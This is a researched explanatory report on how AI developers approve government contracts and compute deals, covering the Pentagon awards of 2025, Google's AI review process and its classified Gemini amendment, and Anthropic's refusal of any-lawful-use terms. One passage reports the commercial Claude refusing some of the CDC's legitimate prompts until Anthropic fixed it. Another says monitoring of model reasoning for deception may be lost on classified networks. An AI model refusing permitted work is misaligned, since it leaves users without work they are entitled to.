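# How AI developers accept government contracts, grants and outside compute, and who approves it

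## What developers accept, and who approves it

Developers of large AI models accept money, business and computing power from governments and other outside bodies. A ministry may buy access to a finished model, pay for a prototype, award a research grant, provide time on a public supercomputer or buy shares in the company. In the summer of 2025, the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since September 2025) signed agreements with four leading American developers. The terms on which it could use their models became the subject of a public dispute early in 2026.

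Someone inside a developer has to approve a government contract, grant or offer of outside compute before it becomes binding. That may be the sales team that found the customer, the chief executive, or a committee. Under central review, a single internal body that did not negotiate the deal must approve it. The argument for central review is that people who have spent months on a deal usually want it to close and may not look hard for reasons to refuse.

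### The forms an offer can take

| Form | What the developer receives | What it owes | Who can enforce the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement contract | Payment for a product or service | Delivery, under negotiated terms and standard clauses | Either party, through a statutory disputes process |
| Other transaction agreement | Payment, usually for research or a prototype | Whatever the parties negotiated | Either party, by whatever procedure they wrote in |
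| Grant | Money for a project with a public purpose | The project, spending records and reports | The funding agency |
| Compute allocation | Processor time on a machine it does not own | Work within the agreed project, usually with reports | The machine's operator, who can cut off access |
| Vendor credits | Free or prepaid use of a cloud company's services | Compliance with the vendor's terms, often before an expiry date | The vendor |
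| Memorandum of understanding | A written statement of intended cooperation | Usually nothing enforceable | Usually nobody in court |
| State investment | Capital, as shares or a loan | Rights for the investor, such as information or votes | The state, as shareholder or lender |

For an ordinary procurement contract in the United States, the Federal Acquisition Regulation supplies default clauses and the Contract Disputes Act provides a route for complaints. The government still has unusual powers as a customer. The procurement lawyer Tillipman (2026) explains in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that it can end a contract for its own convenience and order changes to the work, and that a contractor who objects must typically carry on and claim money afterwards. Some contracts also bring in little revenue. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing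 agency, arranged for federal agencies to have Anthropic's model Claude for up to a year at $1 per agency, a fee that GSA (2025) called "nominal". Anthropic stood to gain users. A later GSA offer for OpenAI's ChatGPT is discounted but charges by use.

An other transaction agreement is a legally binding US government agreement that is not a standard procurement contract, grant or cooperative agreement, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Other Transactions*. The parties negotiate most of its terms. These agreements are exempt from many requirements on solicitation, publication, competition and pricing, but procurement ethics and national security rules still apply, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). The Pentagon counted 496 other transaction actions in fiscal year 2017 and 4,391 in 2022. Executive orders and Pentagon directives call for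 still wider use, but the statutes limit these agreements to research, prototypes and what follows from them. MITRE's *Expanding Other Transaction Authority* (2026) discusses this limit.

The Contract Disputes Act does not cover other transactions, so a developer has only the remedies and termination rights it negotiated. Rivals also have fewer ways to challenge an award, because the Government Accountability Office, which hears most procurement complaints, generally lacks jurisdiction.

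A small prototype agreement can also lead to a much larger production award. According to the Defense Acquisition University's *Prototype Other Transactions*, the Pentagon may award follow-on production without a new competition if it awarded the prototype agreement competitively, the developer completed the prototype successfully, and the original agreement provided for production. An official can certify success for one part of a project while the rest is still under way. Whoever approves the prototype inside the developer is therefore approving the first step towards production.

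Agencies exercise nearly all their control over grants before they pay out the money. For *One Bad NOFO?*, Bateyko and Levy (2025) searched 40,514 funding notices that US non-defence agencies published between 2009 and 2024 for AI terms, and read the 633 that matched. Of these, 407 funded AI or encouraged its use. Only nine grant programmes had review criteria or conditions specific to AI. Agencies can rarely add rules once funding starts, and they seldom use their power to recover money. In one case, housing officials bought security cameras with federal crime-prevention grants, and some used facial recognition to track tenants. The federal housing department found that they had broken no rule, and could only ban the practice in later grants. Such grants go mostly to states, local governments, universities and nonprofits, so the study is better evidence about how agencies write conditions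 than about the large AI companies.

A compute allocation is a grant of processor time on a machine the recipient does not own, and it gives the provider more direct control. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that an owner can shut a user out of physical chips, whereas trained models are easy to copy and share. The provider therefore has the most leverage during training and loses it once the developer moves the finished model elsewhere, so any conditions on release have to be in the agreement from the start.

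Vendor credits work similarly, with a cloud company in the operator's place, and a developer that builds its software around one vendor's machines may find it expensive to switch when the credits run out. A memorandum of understanding usually creates no enforceable duties, but it can put a developer's reputation at stake, and it gives both sides a reason to expect a binding deal later. State investment lasts longer than any of these contracts because the state keeps its votes and its access to information until it sells its shares. One package may combine several of these forms, so a reviewer who sees only the memorandum will miss the rest of the deal.

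### The Pentagon awards of July 2025

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI. CDAO (2025) said the awards were for developing "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps with limited supervision, and stressed that it had used its own purchasing authority to move fast. OpenAI's award had appeared a month earlier in the Department of War's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025). The other three are in the Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025), which lists AIQ Phase LLC instead of xAI. The four notices have almost identical wording, and each describes a fixed-amount prototype other transaction agreement.

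At signature, the Pentagon obligated (legally committed) $1,999,998 to each company, just under 1% of the $200 million ceiling. Breaking Defense (2025) reported this when OpenAI's award was announced, but most announcements led with the larger number, including Kelly (2025), in *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract*, and Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025). At the end of March 2026, the contract database HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012* still showed about $2.0 million obligated to OpenAI, with the end date moved from June 2026 to June 2027. HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590014*, last modified in August 2025, shows the same amount for Anthropic and a term to July 2027. The companies may have received money through other agreements not covered by these entries. On the public record, though, each developer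 had a firm commitment of about $2 million, and the rest depended on later decisions by the Pentagon.

The public learned what the companies owed in return only a year later, through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) is based on more than 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting", but supplying software was only about half of what they took on. All four agreements also provide for a two-way exchange of information. The developers could receive briefings on military operations and threats, and they would comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, brief officials on their models' performance, join simulated exercises and forecast the risks of future models.

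### Rules for customers and rules for the developer

When OpenAI announced its award, it said the contract required the Pentagon to comply with OpenAI's usage policies, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI lands $200 million Pentagon contract to develop AI for national security*. A usage policy is a developer's published rules on what customers may do with its models. It applies to customers through a contract or terms of service, and the developer can relax it for one customer by signing different terms.

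A safety framework is a developer's published set of voluntary commitments on testing and safeguards for its most capable models. Customers are not parties to it, and the developer can usually rewrite it.

A deal can breach a developer's usage policy without breaching its safety framework, or the reverse. If an agency uses an ordinary chatbot to compile files on protesters, it may well have broken the usage policy, but the safety framework doesn't apply. If a developer strips safeguards from its strongest model for an agency with acceptable purposes, the developer may have broken its own commitments even though the customer has done nothing wrong. Reviewers who check only the customer's intended use will miss this second kind of breach.

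Some developers name red lines, which are uses they say they will not permit under any contract. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that Anthropic's red lines concerned mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* sets out a limit on deliberate surveillance of US persons, including surveillance that uses personal data bought on the open market.

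An any-lawful-use term, by contrast, lets the government use a model for every purpose the law allows. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put such language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, and to use models free of usage-policy constraints on lawful military work. Administration officials told Axios that the military could not debate individual uses with a supplier, before or after the event. That is a serious practical point, since a commander cannot wait for a vendor's lawyers. Tillipman replies that under such a term the government is often the only interpreter of the law at the moment of use, and the contractor's remedy comes months or years later.

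Because of that delay, much depends on the safety stack, the technical controls a developer runs around a model, such as trained refusals, monitoring, and classifiers that flag or block certain requests. These controls can stop a use while it is happening, which no contract clause can do. Tillipman thinks they may be the most meaningful protection available, but she notes that it is unclear which provision prevails if the safety stack blocks something lawful and the contract permits every lawful use.

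### One award, from first contact to exit

The published records are fullest for OpenAI's award. HigherGov lists it as competed, through a programme solicitation. The party to the agreement is OpenAI Public Sector LLC. For other transaction agreements, the Pentagon can work from white papers and oral presentations instead of formal bids, so a company's government-sales staff may be well into the process before anyone else there sees the text of an agreement. Refusing is easiest at first contact, when nobody has promised anything. A reviewer can also give the negotiators a list of terms they must obtain.

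Developers have the most room to set conditions during negotiation, because nearly everything in an other transaction is open to bargaining. The record of OpenAI's negotiation is unclear. One version of its contract described models for national security work with "minimal refusal rates", meaning they seldom turn down a request. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that both sides signed a paper on 6 February 2026 accepting a contract version with the same number as this one. OpenAI says that the released text was a Pentagon draft and that it rejected the phrase. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the text was final, then withdrew the confirmation, and the Pentagon had not produced the correct document when the article appeared. If OpenAI's account is right, somebody at the company read the draft closely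 and got it changed, but outsiders cannot tell who.

Government rules determine which official approves an award, depending on the organisation and the amount, and Congress must receive 30 days' notice of any award above $500 million. The four awards were worth up to $800 million together, but each was well below the threshold, which applies to each transaction separately, according to the Defense Acquisition University. The developer decides who must approve the award on its own side, and central review would be part of that process. The reviewer can refuse, approve, or approve with conditions, and should see the final text again just before signature because versions are easily mixed up.

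Before the model is in use, a reviewer can still stop the deal or build in ways to monitor it later, such as logs, staff with security clearance, notice of new uses, and a duty to seek approval again if the purpose changes. When a model reaches its user through another company, some of the important terms may be in the commercial agreement between that company and the developer, so a reviewer needs to read that agreement too. Claude, for example, reached the Pentagon's classified networks through Palantir, a defence software contractor.

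Developers seldom renew an agreement in a single step. The Pentagon and the developers amended the 2025 agreements repeatedly, adding deliverables that the government has redacted, and on 27 February 2026 OpenAI signed an amendment that opened classified networks to its models. A review of only the original agreement would have covered a prototype but not the classified deployment. Refusing an amendment is also risky. When Anthropic refused one, the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk, which bars a supplier's products from specified government systems and contracts. A federal judge overturned the designation in August 2026.

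A developer that terminates its contract withdraws the whole service and cannot undo what the customer has already done with it. In wartime, the developer may not be able to terminate. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would use government powers to keep Claude running until it had a replacement.

### Conflicts of interest

A personal conflict of interest arises when someone involved in a decision stands to gain from it, such as an official who owns shares in a bidder or an executive who hopes for a government post. The usual remedy is recusal, which means taking no part in the decision.

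Recusal does little to resolve an organisational conflict of interest, in which a contractor's other business could bias its work for the government or give it an unfair advantage (US procurement rules address this separately). The whole firm has the interest, so nobody inside it can take over the decision. The risk forecasts in the 2025 agreements are an example. The justification given in the contracts is that developers can see the next generation of models coming and can keep the Pentagon from being surprised. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that such forecasts have so far offered little evidence and favoured risks that suit the companies, and that independent assessment would serve the public better. That is one expert's judgement of past forecasts, but the conflict exists whether or not she is right, because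 the firms that advise the Pentagon on the dangers of new models also hope to sell it those models.

Governments can also have a conflict of interest when they are both customer and overseer. The Pentagon buys models, makes the initial decision about which uses are lawful, and can move to exclude a supplier that disagrees. A developer in a dispute with such a customer therefore risks damage to the rest of its business.

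### Five questions for every case

A supercomputer grant and a classified military contract have little in common on paper. Five questions make them comparable.

1. Who decided? Public notices name the company that holds an award, and hardly ever the person or committee that could have said no.
2. By what test? A usage policy, a safety framework, a legal check and a commercial forecast can each give a different answer to the same offer.
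3. On what conditions? These include conditions outside the main contract, in the safety stack or in a reseller's agreement.
4. Who could check? For the July 2025 awards, outsiders needed a lawsuit to read even the redacted terms.
5. What happened when the deal conflicted with a safety commitment or a private interest?

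## Google: internal review from Project Maven to the 2026 classified agreement

Google set up a formal review of its AI products and deals in 2018, the year its staff protested a Pentagon contract called Project Maven. It has published a fair amount about how that review is supposed to work. In April 2026, Google gave the Pentagon access to its Gemini models on classified networks, on terms that hundreds of its employees had asked it to refuse.

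### Project Maven and the AI Principles

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse footage from surveillance drones and help find targets. Thousands of Google employees objected to the company's involvement, and several resigned. In June 2018 an executive told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired the following year, according to an AFP report carried in Adevărul's *Google renunţă la o colaborare în domeniul inteligenţei artificiale cu Pentagonul*. The press valued the contract at $10 million, so Google gave up little money, but it lost some standing with the military. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) recounts a March 2026 New York Times report that some Pentagon officials were still reluctant to rely on Google because of Maven. Turner was a research scientist at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, until he resigned over the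 2026 agreement.

Google published its AI Principles in the same month as the Maven announcement. Turner writes that employee pressure forced the company to adopt them. That may be only part of the reason, since *Taking care of business with Responsible AI* (Frey, 2020) dates the start of the drafting to mid-2017. Frey was then a director in Google Cloud, which sells computing and AI services to outside customers.

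The Principles combined general aims, such as social benefit and accountability, with a list headed "Applications we will not pursue". The list covered AI likely to cause "overall harm", weapons "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. It was much less open to argument than the general aims, and it stayed in place for more than six years.

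In October 2018 Google cited the Principles when it declined to bid for JEDI, a ten-year Pentagon cloud contract worth $10 billion. A spokesman told Hellard, in *Google drops out of $10bn Pentagon cloud project*, that the company could not be sure the work would fit the Principles and that it lacked government certifications for parts of the job. He added that Google would have bid for some of the work if the Pentagon had been willing to use several suppliers. Because Google gave several reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether the Principles alone would have stopped the bid.

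### How the review works

Six months after publishing the Principles, Google announced a "formal review structure" for new projects, products and deals, and said it had already carried out more than 100 reviews. *The AI Principles Review Process*, an undated one-page summary from Google, lists the steps of a review in order but warns that each review is different.

A review starts at intake, when any team can ask for advice and the reviewers also look through a pipeline of research papers, product ideas and other projects. They then identify which principles apply to the proposal.

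Reviewers then estimate the scale and scope of the possible benefits and harms. They consult colleagues who specialise in privacy, security or fairness, and compare the proposal with earlier decisions that serve as precedents, such as Google's approach to facial recognition.

The reviewers then decide whether Google should pursue the application. If the decision could affect several products, they refer it to a council of senior executives. Either group's decision can become a precedent for later reviews.

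In the last step, adjustment, reviewers can recommend technical tests, bring in outside advisers such as human rights experts, and propose changes that the product team then makes.

Three groups share this work. The day-to-day team includes social scientists, ethicists, human rights specialists, privacy advisers and lawyers, some of them part-time. The second group is made up of senior experts from across Alphabet, Google's parent company. The third, the executive council, sits above the other two. Google later called it the Advanced Technology Review Council and described it in *An update on our work in responsible innovation* as a group of senior research, product and business leaders. Some divisions, including Cloud and Health, also have their own committees. 9to5Google noted that Google did not name the leaders or members of any group when it announced the structure.

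Formally, the reviewers can block a sale. A review ends in approval, approval with conditions, or non-approval, and the council makes the final decision in the hardest cases. The early refusals that Google made public mostly concern products, such as a general-purpose facial recognition service it held back in 2018. The arrangement is close to central review, but weaker because the council includes business leaders who may have an interest in the deals it reviews.

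Which deals get reviewed is harder to establish. In 2020, according to Frey, Google Cloud ran separate reviews of products and customer deals. The deal reviews took place early, well before signing, and covered only deals in which Google would build custom AI for the client. Cloud had already examined its standard products, so Frey's team kept the deal reviews for custom and unusual uses of them.

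That is a sensible way to save effort for a company with many ordinary customers. It works less well for an army or an intelligence service, where the danger lies in who the customer is and what it wants to do. Frey herself rejects ethics checklists because a decision depends on "the intersection of the technology, the data, the use case" and the setting. A product review finished years earlier can't account for a use that nobody had yet proposed.

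Google does not publish every decision. Frey argues that doing so would breach the company's privacy commitments, and that people can trust a process they understand even when they disagree with a result. But this keeps the "case law" inside the company, so outsiders cannot check whether reviewers treat similar customers alike. The published descriptions of the process are also getting old. Google now presents it as a four-phase "AI Responsibility Lifecycle", from early research to monitoring after launch, and the rules on which deals need review may have changed too.

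### Project Nimbus

Project Nimbus is a $1.2 billion agreement under which Google and Amazon supply cloud infrastructure and AI technology to Israel. Google has maintained that the project was not intended for sensitive weapons or intelligence work, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, describes it as supplying advanced AI tools to Israel's military and its leading weapons manufacturers. The two accounts can both be true, because Google's wording concerns the project's intended purpose, and a customer can put general cloud services to uses the seller did not intend.

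In May 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5% of its staff, signed a letter asking Google to drop its contracts with military organisations. They argued that selling AI to armies at war broke the company's AI rules, according to TIME, which obtained the letter. They also asked for an investigation into how military customers were using DeepMind's technology, and for a new governance body. Google had taken no decisive action on these requests when TechRadar published *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts*. One signatory complained that the company's statement on Nimbus was so vague that staff were "none the wiser" about what it meant.

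The letter exposed a split over who decides, because the people with the strongest objections built the models while another division negotiated the contracts. DeepMind had a history of keeping its technology away from the military, and Google had accepted that condition when it bought the laboratory in 2014. But Cloud was selling AI developed at DeepMind to several governments and their armed forces.

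In April 2024 Google dismissed 50 employees after demonstrations against its ties to the Israeli government, according to *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* (Urwin, 2026). Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, then told the whole company that Google was "a business" and not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics".

Google kept the contract. In October 2026, when the BBC asked about its military work, the company said in general terms that its government contracts go through reviews against its principles and acceptable-use policies. If Israel's agencies mostly buy standard cloud services, and if Google Cloud applied the rule that Frey described in 2020, most of what Nimbus delivers would have gone through product reviews that did not consider a particular customer.

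### What the February 2025 change meant for reviewers

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the prohibitions on weapons and surveillance from its AI Principles. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement. The revised Principles still call for human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, as Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind employees resign over Pentagon AI deals, citing ethical concerns* notes.

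Until then, a reviewer could object that a proposal fell into a forbidden category, whatever its expected benefits. The remaining test is whether a project's benefits outweigh its risks. Hassabis has said that they have "got to substantially outweigh the risk of harm", and that nothing about the principles had changed. A reviewer who opposes a weapons project now has to win an argument about benefits and risks against colleagues who can cite national security and revenue.

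Turner objects that a rule for weighing each case as it comes is not a principle, because principles are meant to bind people before the pressure starts. Hassabis defends the opposite view in a passage that Turner quotes from a book about DeepMind. He says that rules fixed years ahead will probably draw the lines in the wrong places, and that he can do more for safety from a seat at the table than through a governance board. Both problems are real, since rules can become outdated and judgement can give way under pressure. Google's record better supports Turner's concern, because the company dropped its weapons rule about a year before the Pentagon began demanding unrestricted use from its suppliers.

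The removal may have changed less than it seems. The old rule applied to technology whose *principal* purpose was to injure people, which does not clearly cover a chatbot that an army uses for logistics, translation and occasionally targeting. Reviewers might therefore have approved the 2026 classified agreement under the 2018 text as well.

They still had some power after the change. In January 2026 Google entered a $100 million Pentagon prize contest for technology that would let a commander direct swarms of autonomous drones by voice. Its entry advanced, but on 11 February Google told the government that it was withdrawing. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports, based on records Bloomberg saw, that the decision followed an internal ethics review. Google's official reason was a lack of "resourcing". UAS Vision's reprint of the article,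 *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, adds that the later stages of the contest included "target-related awareness and sharing" and "launch to termination". Several Google employees who had worked on the entry were disappointed.

This is the best evidence that Google's review can stop a military project, and it is public only because someone let reporters see the records. A company spokesperson said Google had decided to concentrate on work better suited to its models, and did not answer questions about an ethics review. Anthropic judged the same contest differently. It concluded that its proposal stayed within its red lines and entered, but the Pentagon did not select it.

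### The classified agreement of April 2026

Google received one of the Pentagon's July 2025 awards, and in December 2025 it agreed to put Gemini on GenAI.mil, an unclassified Pentagon platform open to about three million civilian and military staff. In late April 2026, Google and the Pentagon amended Google's existing contract to extend Gemini to classified networks, which the military uses for work that includes mission planning and weapons targeting.

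One news outlet, The Information, made the terms public, citing a person familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify them at the time, according to The Standard's *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon The Information reports*. Google later confirmed that it had amended the contract, but as of 1 May it had not commented on the details. The wording below is therefore as reported, and the full text could qualify it.

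The Pentagon may use the models for "any lawful government purpose". Defense Secretary Hegseth had ordered in January that every AI contract include this kind of any-lawful-use term.

A second clause deals with autonomous weapons, including the choice of targets, and with domestic mass surveillance. The parties agree that they do not intend the system for either purpose, and that it "should not be used for" them "without appropriate human oversight and control", according to eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* (2026). Lawyers normally write "shall not" when drafting binding duties, and legal experts told Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that the clause creates no obligation Google could enforce. The clause also covers only domestic surveillance and leaves "appropriate" undefined. The condition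 about human oversight can be read as applying to surveillance as well as weapons, in which case mass surveillance under human supervision would be consistent with the clause.

Government agencies can lawfully buy personal data from commercial brokers and use a model to combine the scattered records into a detailed picture of someone's life. This practice worries critics most, and even a firm prohibition might not cover it. Legal experts told Nolan that current US law permits it, although several statutes and the Fourth Amendment seem at first to forbid mass surveillance of Americans.

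Google also has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". Under the reported terms, it must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks, which limits its ability to rely on its safety stack in place of a veto. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, reads this as a duty to remove any safeguard that prevents a lawful use. Tillipman found the conflict between safeguards and lawful use unresolved, but on Bullock's reading, Google's contract resolves it in the government's favour.

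That clause also complicates Google's description of the deal. The spokesperson told Bloomberg that Google was giving the Pentagon access to existing models rather than building custom ones. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal* similarly distinguishes selling general-purpose models, which Google accepts, from the drone work it abandoned. This matches the distinction Cloud used in 2020 to decide which deals needed a review. But once Google alters a model's filters for one customer, the model is no longer quite the standard product that the reviewers examined. A review that treated the amendment as a sale of standard access would have missed the part of the deal that most needed attention.

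Accounts of how closely Google can monitor the use of its models are partly guesswork. Turner says managers reassured staff by describing the arrangement as access through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model. A commercial provider can normally scan those requests for abuse. Turner doubts Google can do so here, because classified systems must be isolated from commercial cloud infrastructure, and he guesses that Google installs servers inside the military's own network. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher who resigned in October, told the BBC that Google "seems to have" no veto and limited visibility. Neither man claims to have seen the technical design.

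If they are right, the consequences go beyond misuse by the customer. Google's safety framework discusses monitoring a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering, for signs of deception. Turner points out that this requires trained people who can read the text. Google's staff could not do so on an isolated network, and he sees no sign that the military has people ready to take over. A usage policy would not solve this problem, which arises even when every request is lawful and well meant.

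Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence, said that on the available evidence Google's terms were "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's. Bullock agreed that OpenAI seemed to have obtained some contractual guarantee on surveillance where Google had none, but warned that unpublished parts of OpenAI's contract might undercut it.

Google had reasons to sign. OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar language. Anthropic had refused, and the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said that Gemini was saving thousands of staff hours every week and that he did not want to depend on one supplier. Hassabis has argued that the world has become more dangerous and that companies in democracies need to work with their governments. Turner accepts for the sake of argument that the military needs AI, but replies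 that Google could have offered it for some uses and declined others. He sent Hassabis draft limits and a plan for an internal review body, but senior policy staff never gave him an assessment.

The public record does not identify who approved the amendment. Turner holds Pichai responsible for signing it. He also says that senior managers had assured him for weeks that Google would not accept such a deal, though he concedes that readers cannot check his account of private conversations. Both Turner and an anonymous DeepMind researcher quoted by Nolan say that Google never announced the agreement to its staff, some of whom did not know it existed.

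### The petition and the resignations

Opposition had begun in February, when about 250 employees signed an internal petition asking Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to stop any deal that allowed mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Dean later signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. On Monday 27 April, more than 600 employees sent Pichai a letter urging him to refuse all classified work. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports that they included more than 20 directors and vice presidents. The signatories argued that Google could not monitor its models on a classified network, so it could rule out harmful use only by refusing the work. News of the deal broke the next day, and Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* dates the amendment to 27 April.

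The letter had about a thousand signatures by early May, whereas the Maven protest had drawn thousands and succeeded. A former employee who resigned over Maven gave Nolan two explanations for the difference: layoffs have weakened tech workers' position, and after 2018 Google closed many of the internal mailing lists and the internal social network that staff had used to organise. Google also had more to lose in 2026. It could drop a small contract in 2018 without much fear of reprisal, but now it had just seen the government try to shut a competitor out of defence work.

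DeepMind's British staff asked management on 5 May to recognise two unions, and the organisers wanted to end the use of Google's AI by Israel and the US military, according to AFP's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026).

Turner resigned in June and published his essay in July. He knew of one other person who had left over the deal by then, René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Android, who wrote that management had "lost its moral compass". In August, Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) listed public resignations over the agreement, late models and the loss of researchers to competitors among the pressures on the company as Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive.

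Two more researchers left in October. Kirsch called Google's governance "not sufficient or meaningful enough" for military and classified settings, and said current models were not robust enough for such work. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned later that month after three years at DeepMind, citing the company's work for the US and Israeli militaries. She had stopped working the day after the April deal became public, using sick leave and holiday. Liguori told the BBC that colleagues feared retaliation and felt watched. An anonymous employee predicted a "changing of the guard", in which new recruits who accept military work replace the people who object to it.

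### Google's defence of its process

Google responded to the October resignations by telling the BBC that it would "follow a consistent process for reviewing and entering these contracts" with public bodies around the world, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*. It said the process includes checks against its acceptable-use policies and AI principles, that employees have dedicated channels for raising concerns, and that its policies prohibit retaliation.

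Google describes what happens before it signs a deal, while Kirsch, Liguori and Turner object mainly to what happens afterwards, when the customer chooses the uses, can have the filters changed, and may be the only party able to see the results. Their objections could hold even if Google reviews deals consistently before signing. The drone withdrawal suggests that the review sometimes decides the outcome.

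The statement is less convincing as an account of the April amendment. Reviewers need some idea of the uses to weigh benefits against harms, and they learn very little from a contract that permits any lawful purpose on a secret network. Checking such a contract against an acceptable-use policy doesn't help much either if Google has to loosen the safeguards on request. Google could answer part of this criticism without revealing anything classified by saying which body reviewed the amendment, whether that body knew about the clause on safety settings, and whether it attached any conditions.

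## Anthropic: refusing the Pentagon's terms, and the court rulings that followed

Anthropic refused the any-lawful-use term two months before Google accepted it in its classified amendment. Anthropic already supplied the military and wanted to continue, but with two uses of its model Claude ruled out. The Trump administration responded by trying to exclude the company from all federal work, which Anthropic challenged in two courts. In August 2026 a judge in California ruled that officials had illegally punished the company for its public criticism. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate Pentagon decision to keep Claude out of its supply chain.

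### What Anthropic had accepted

Because of the lawsuits, the public knows Anthropic's terms in more detail than Google's. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a group of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. After vetting Anthropic for 18 months, the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance, which allowed it to support classified projects.

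Anthropic loosened its controls for these customers. The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection: training that steers the model's behaviour, real-time safeguards that detect harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, and a usage policy. Claude Gov's real-time safeguards are much weaker. Its monitoring system records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the system cannot block anything.

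The usage policy for the Pentagon's platform partners was looser too. By January 2026 it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, as it had from the start.

Both were written terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing, and it could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. Once Claude is running on a Pentagon system, Anthropic cannot read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test before the Pentagon approves it. The government did not contest the evidence for this in Anthropic's case, whereas Google's critics could only guess that its classified agreement worked in a similar way.

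An earlier problem at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) became important in court. In 2025 the agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the CDC and its partners to fix this, and Lin found no sign that the agency suspected Anthropic of malice or disliked the solution.

### Who decided, and on what grounds

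Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, handled the negotiation himself. Between 4 December 2025 and 4 March 2026 he exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, joined Amodei for the decisive meeting with Defense Secretary Hegseth in February. Amodei then announced the company's refusal in a public statement.

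Lin's order does not mention a role for Anthropic's board, its safety framework, or its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that can elect some of the directors. The case was about the government's conduct, so Lin did not need to ask how Anthropic reached its position, and any of the three could have played a part. The two prohibitions were in the usage policy, so keeping them would not have required a decision under the safety framework.

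Amodei gave Michael a different reason for each prohibition. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes new kinds possible that lawmakers had not addressed, and that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended. On weapons, he argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake might cause. Anthropic also told the court that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders had created it. Outsiders could in principle test the claim about reliability, and a better model might one day resolve that objection, but better performance would not settle the objection about the company's purpose, which is a matter of values.

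Anthropic may have been willing to make exceptions to its red lines. Michael said in a court declaration that the company's leaders had discussed exceptions at a meeting on 4 December. He said the Pentagon would have had to call Anthropic in real time to get one, and he treated this as a demand for a role in approving military operations. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. If Michael described the meeting accurately, the offer made the policy more flexible but also harder for a military customer to accept, because someone at Anthropic would have had to be available to rule on an operation in progress.

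Central review is usually motivated by the worry that whoever negotiates a deal will favor signing it, but Amodei negotiated and still refused. His refusal worked as a check in this case, but it depended on one executive's views, and the public record does not show what would have happened if he had wanted to sign.

### The demand for any lawful use

The dispute began in the autumn of 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept two prohibitions.

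On 9 January 2026 Hegseth made the demand a general policy in his memorandum *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. The order on any-lawful-use terms described earlier is in the memorandum's subsection on responsible AI, headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". After that, Michael could not easily make an exception for Anthropic, because it would go against his own department's policy.

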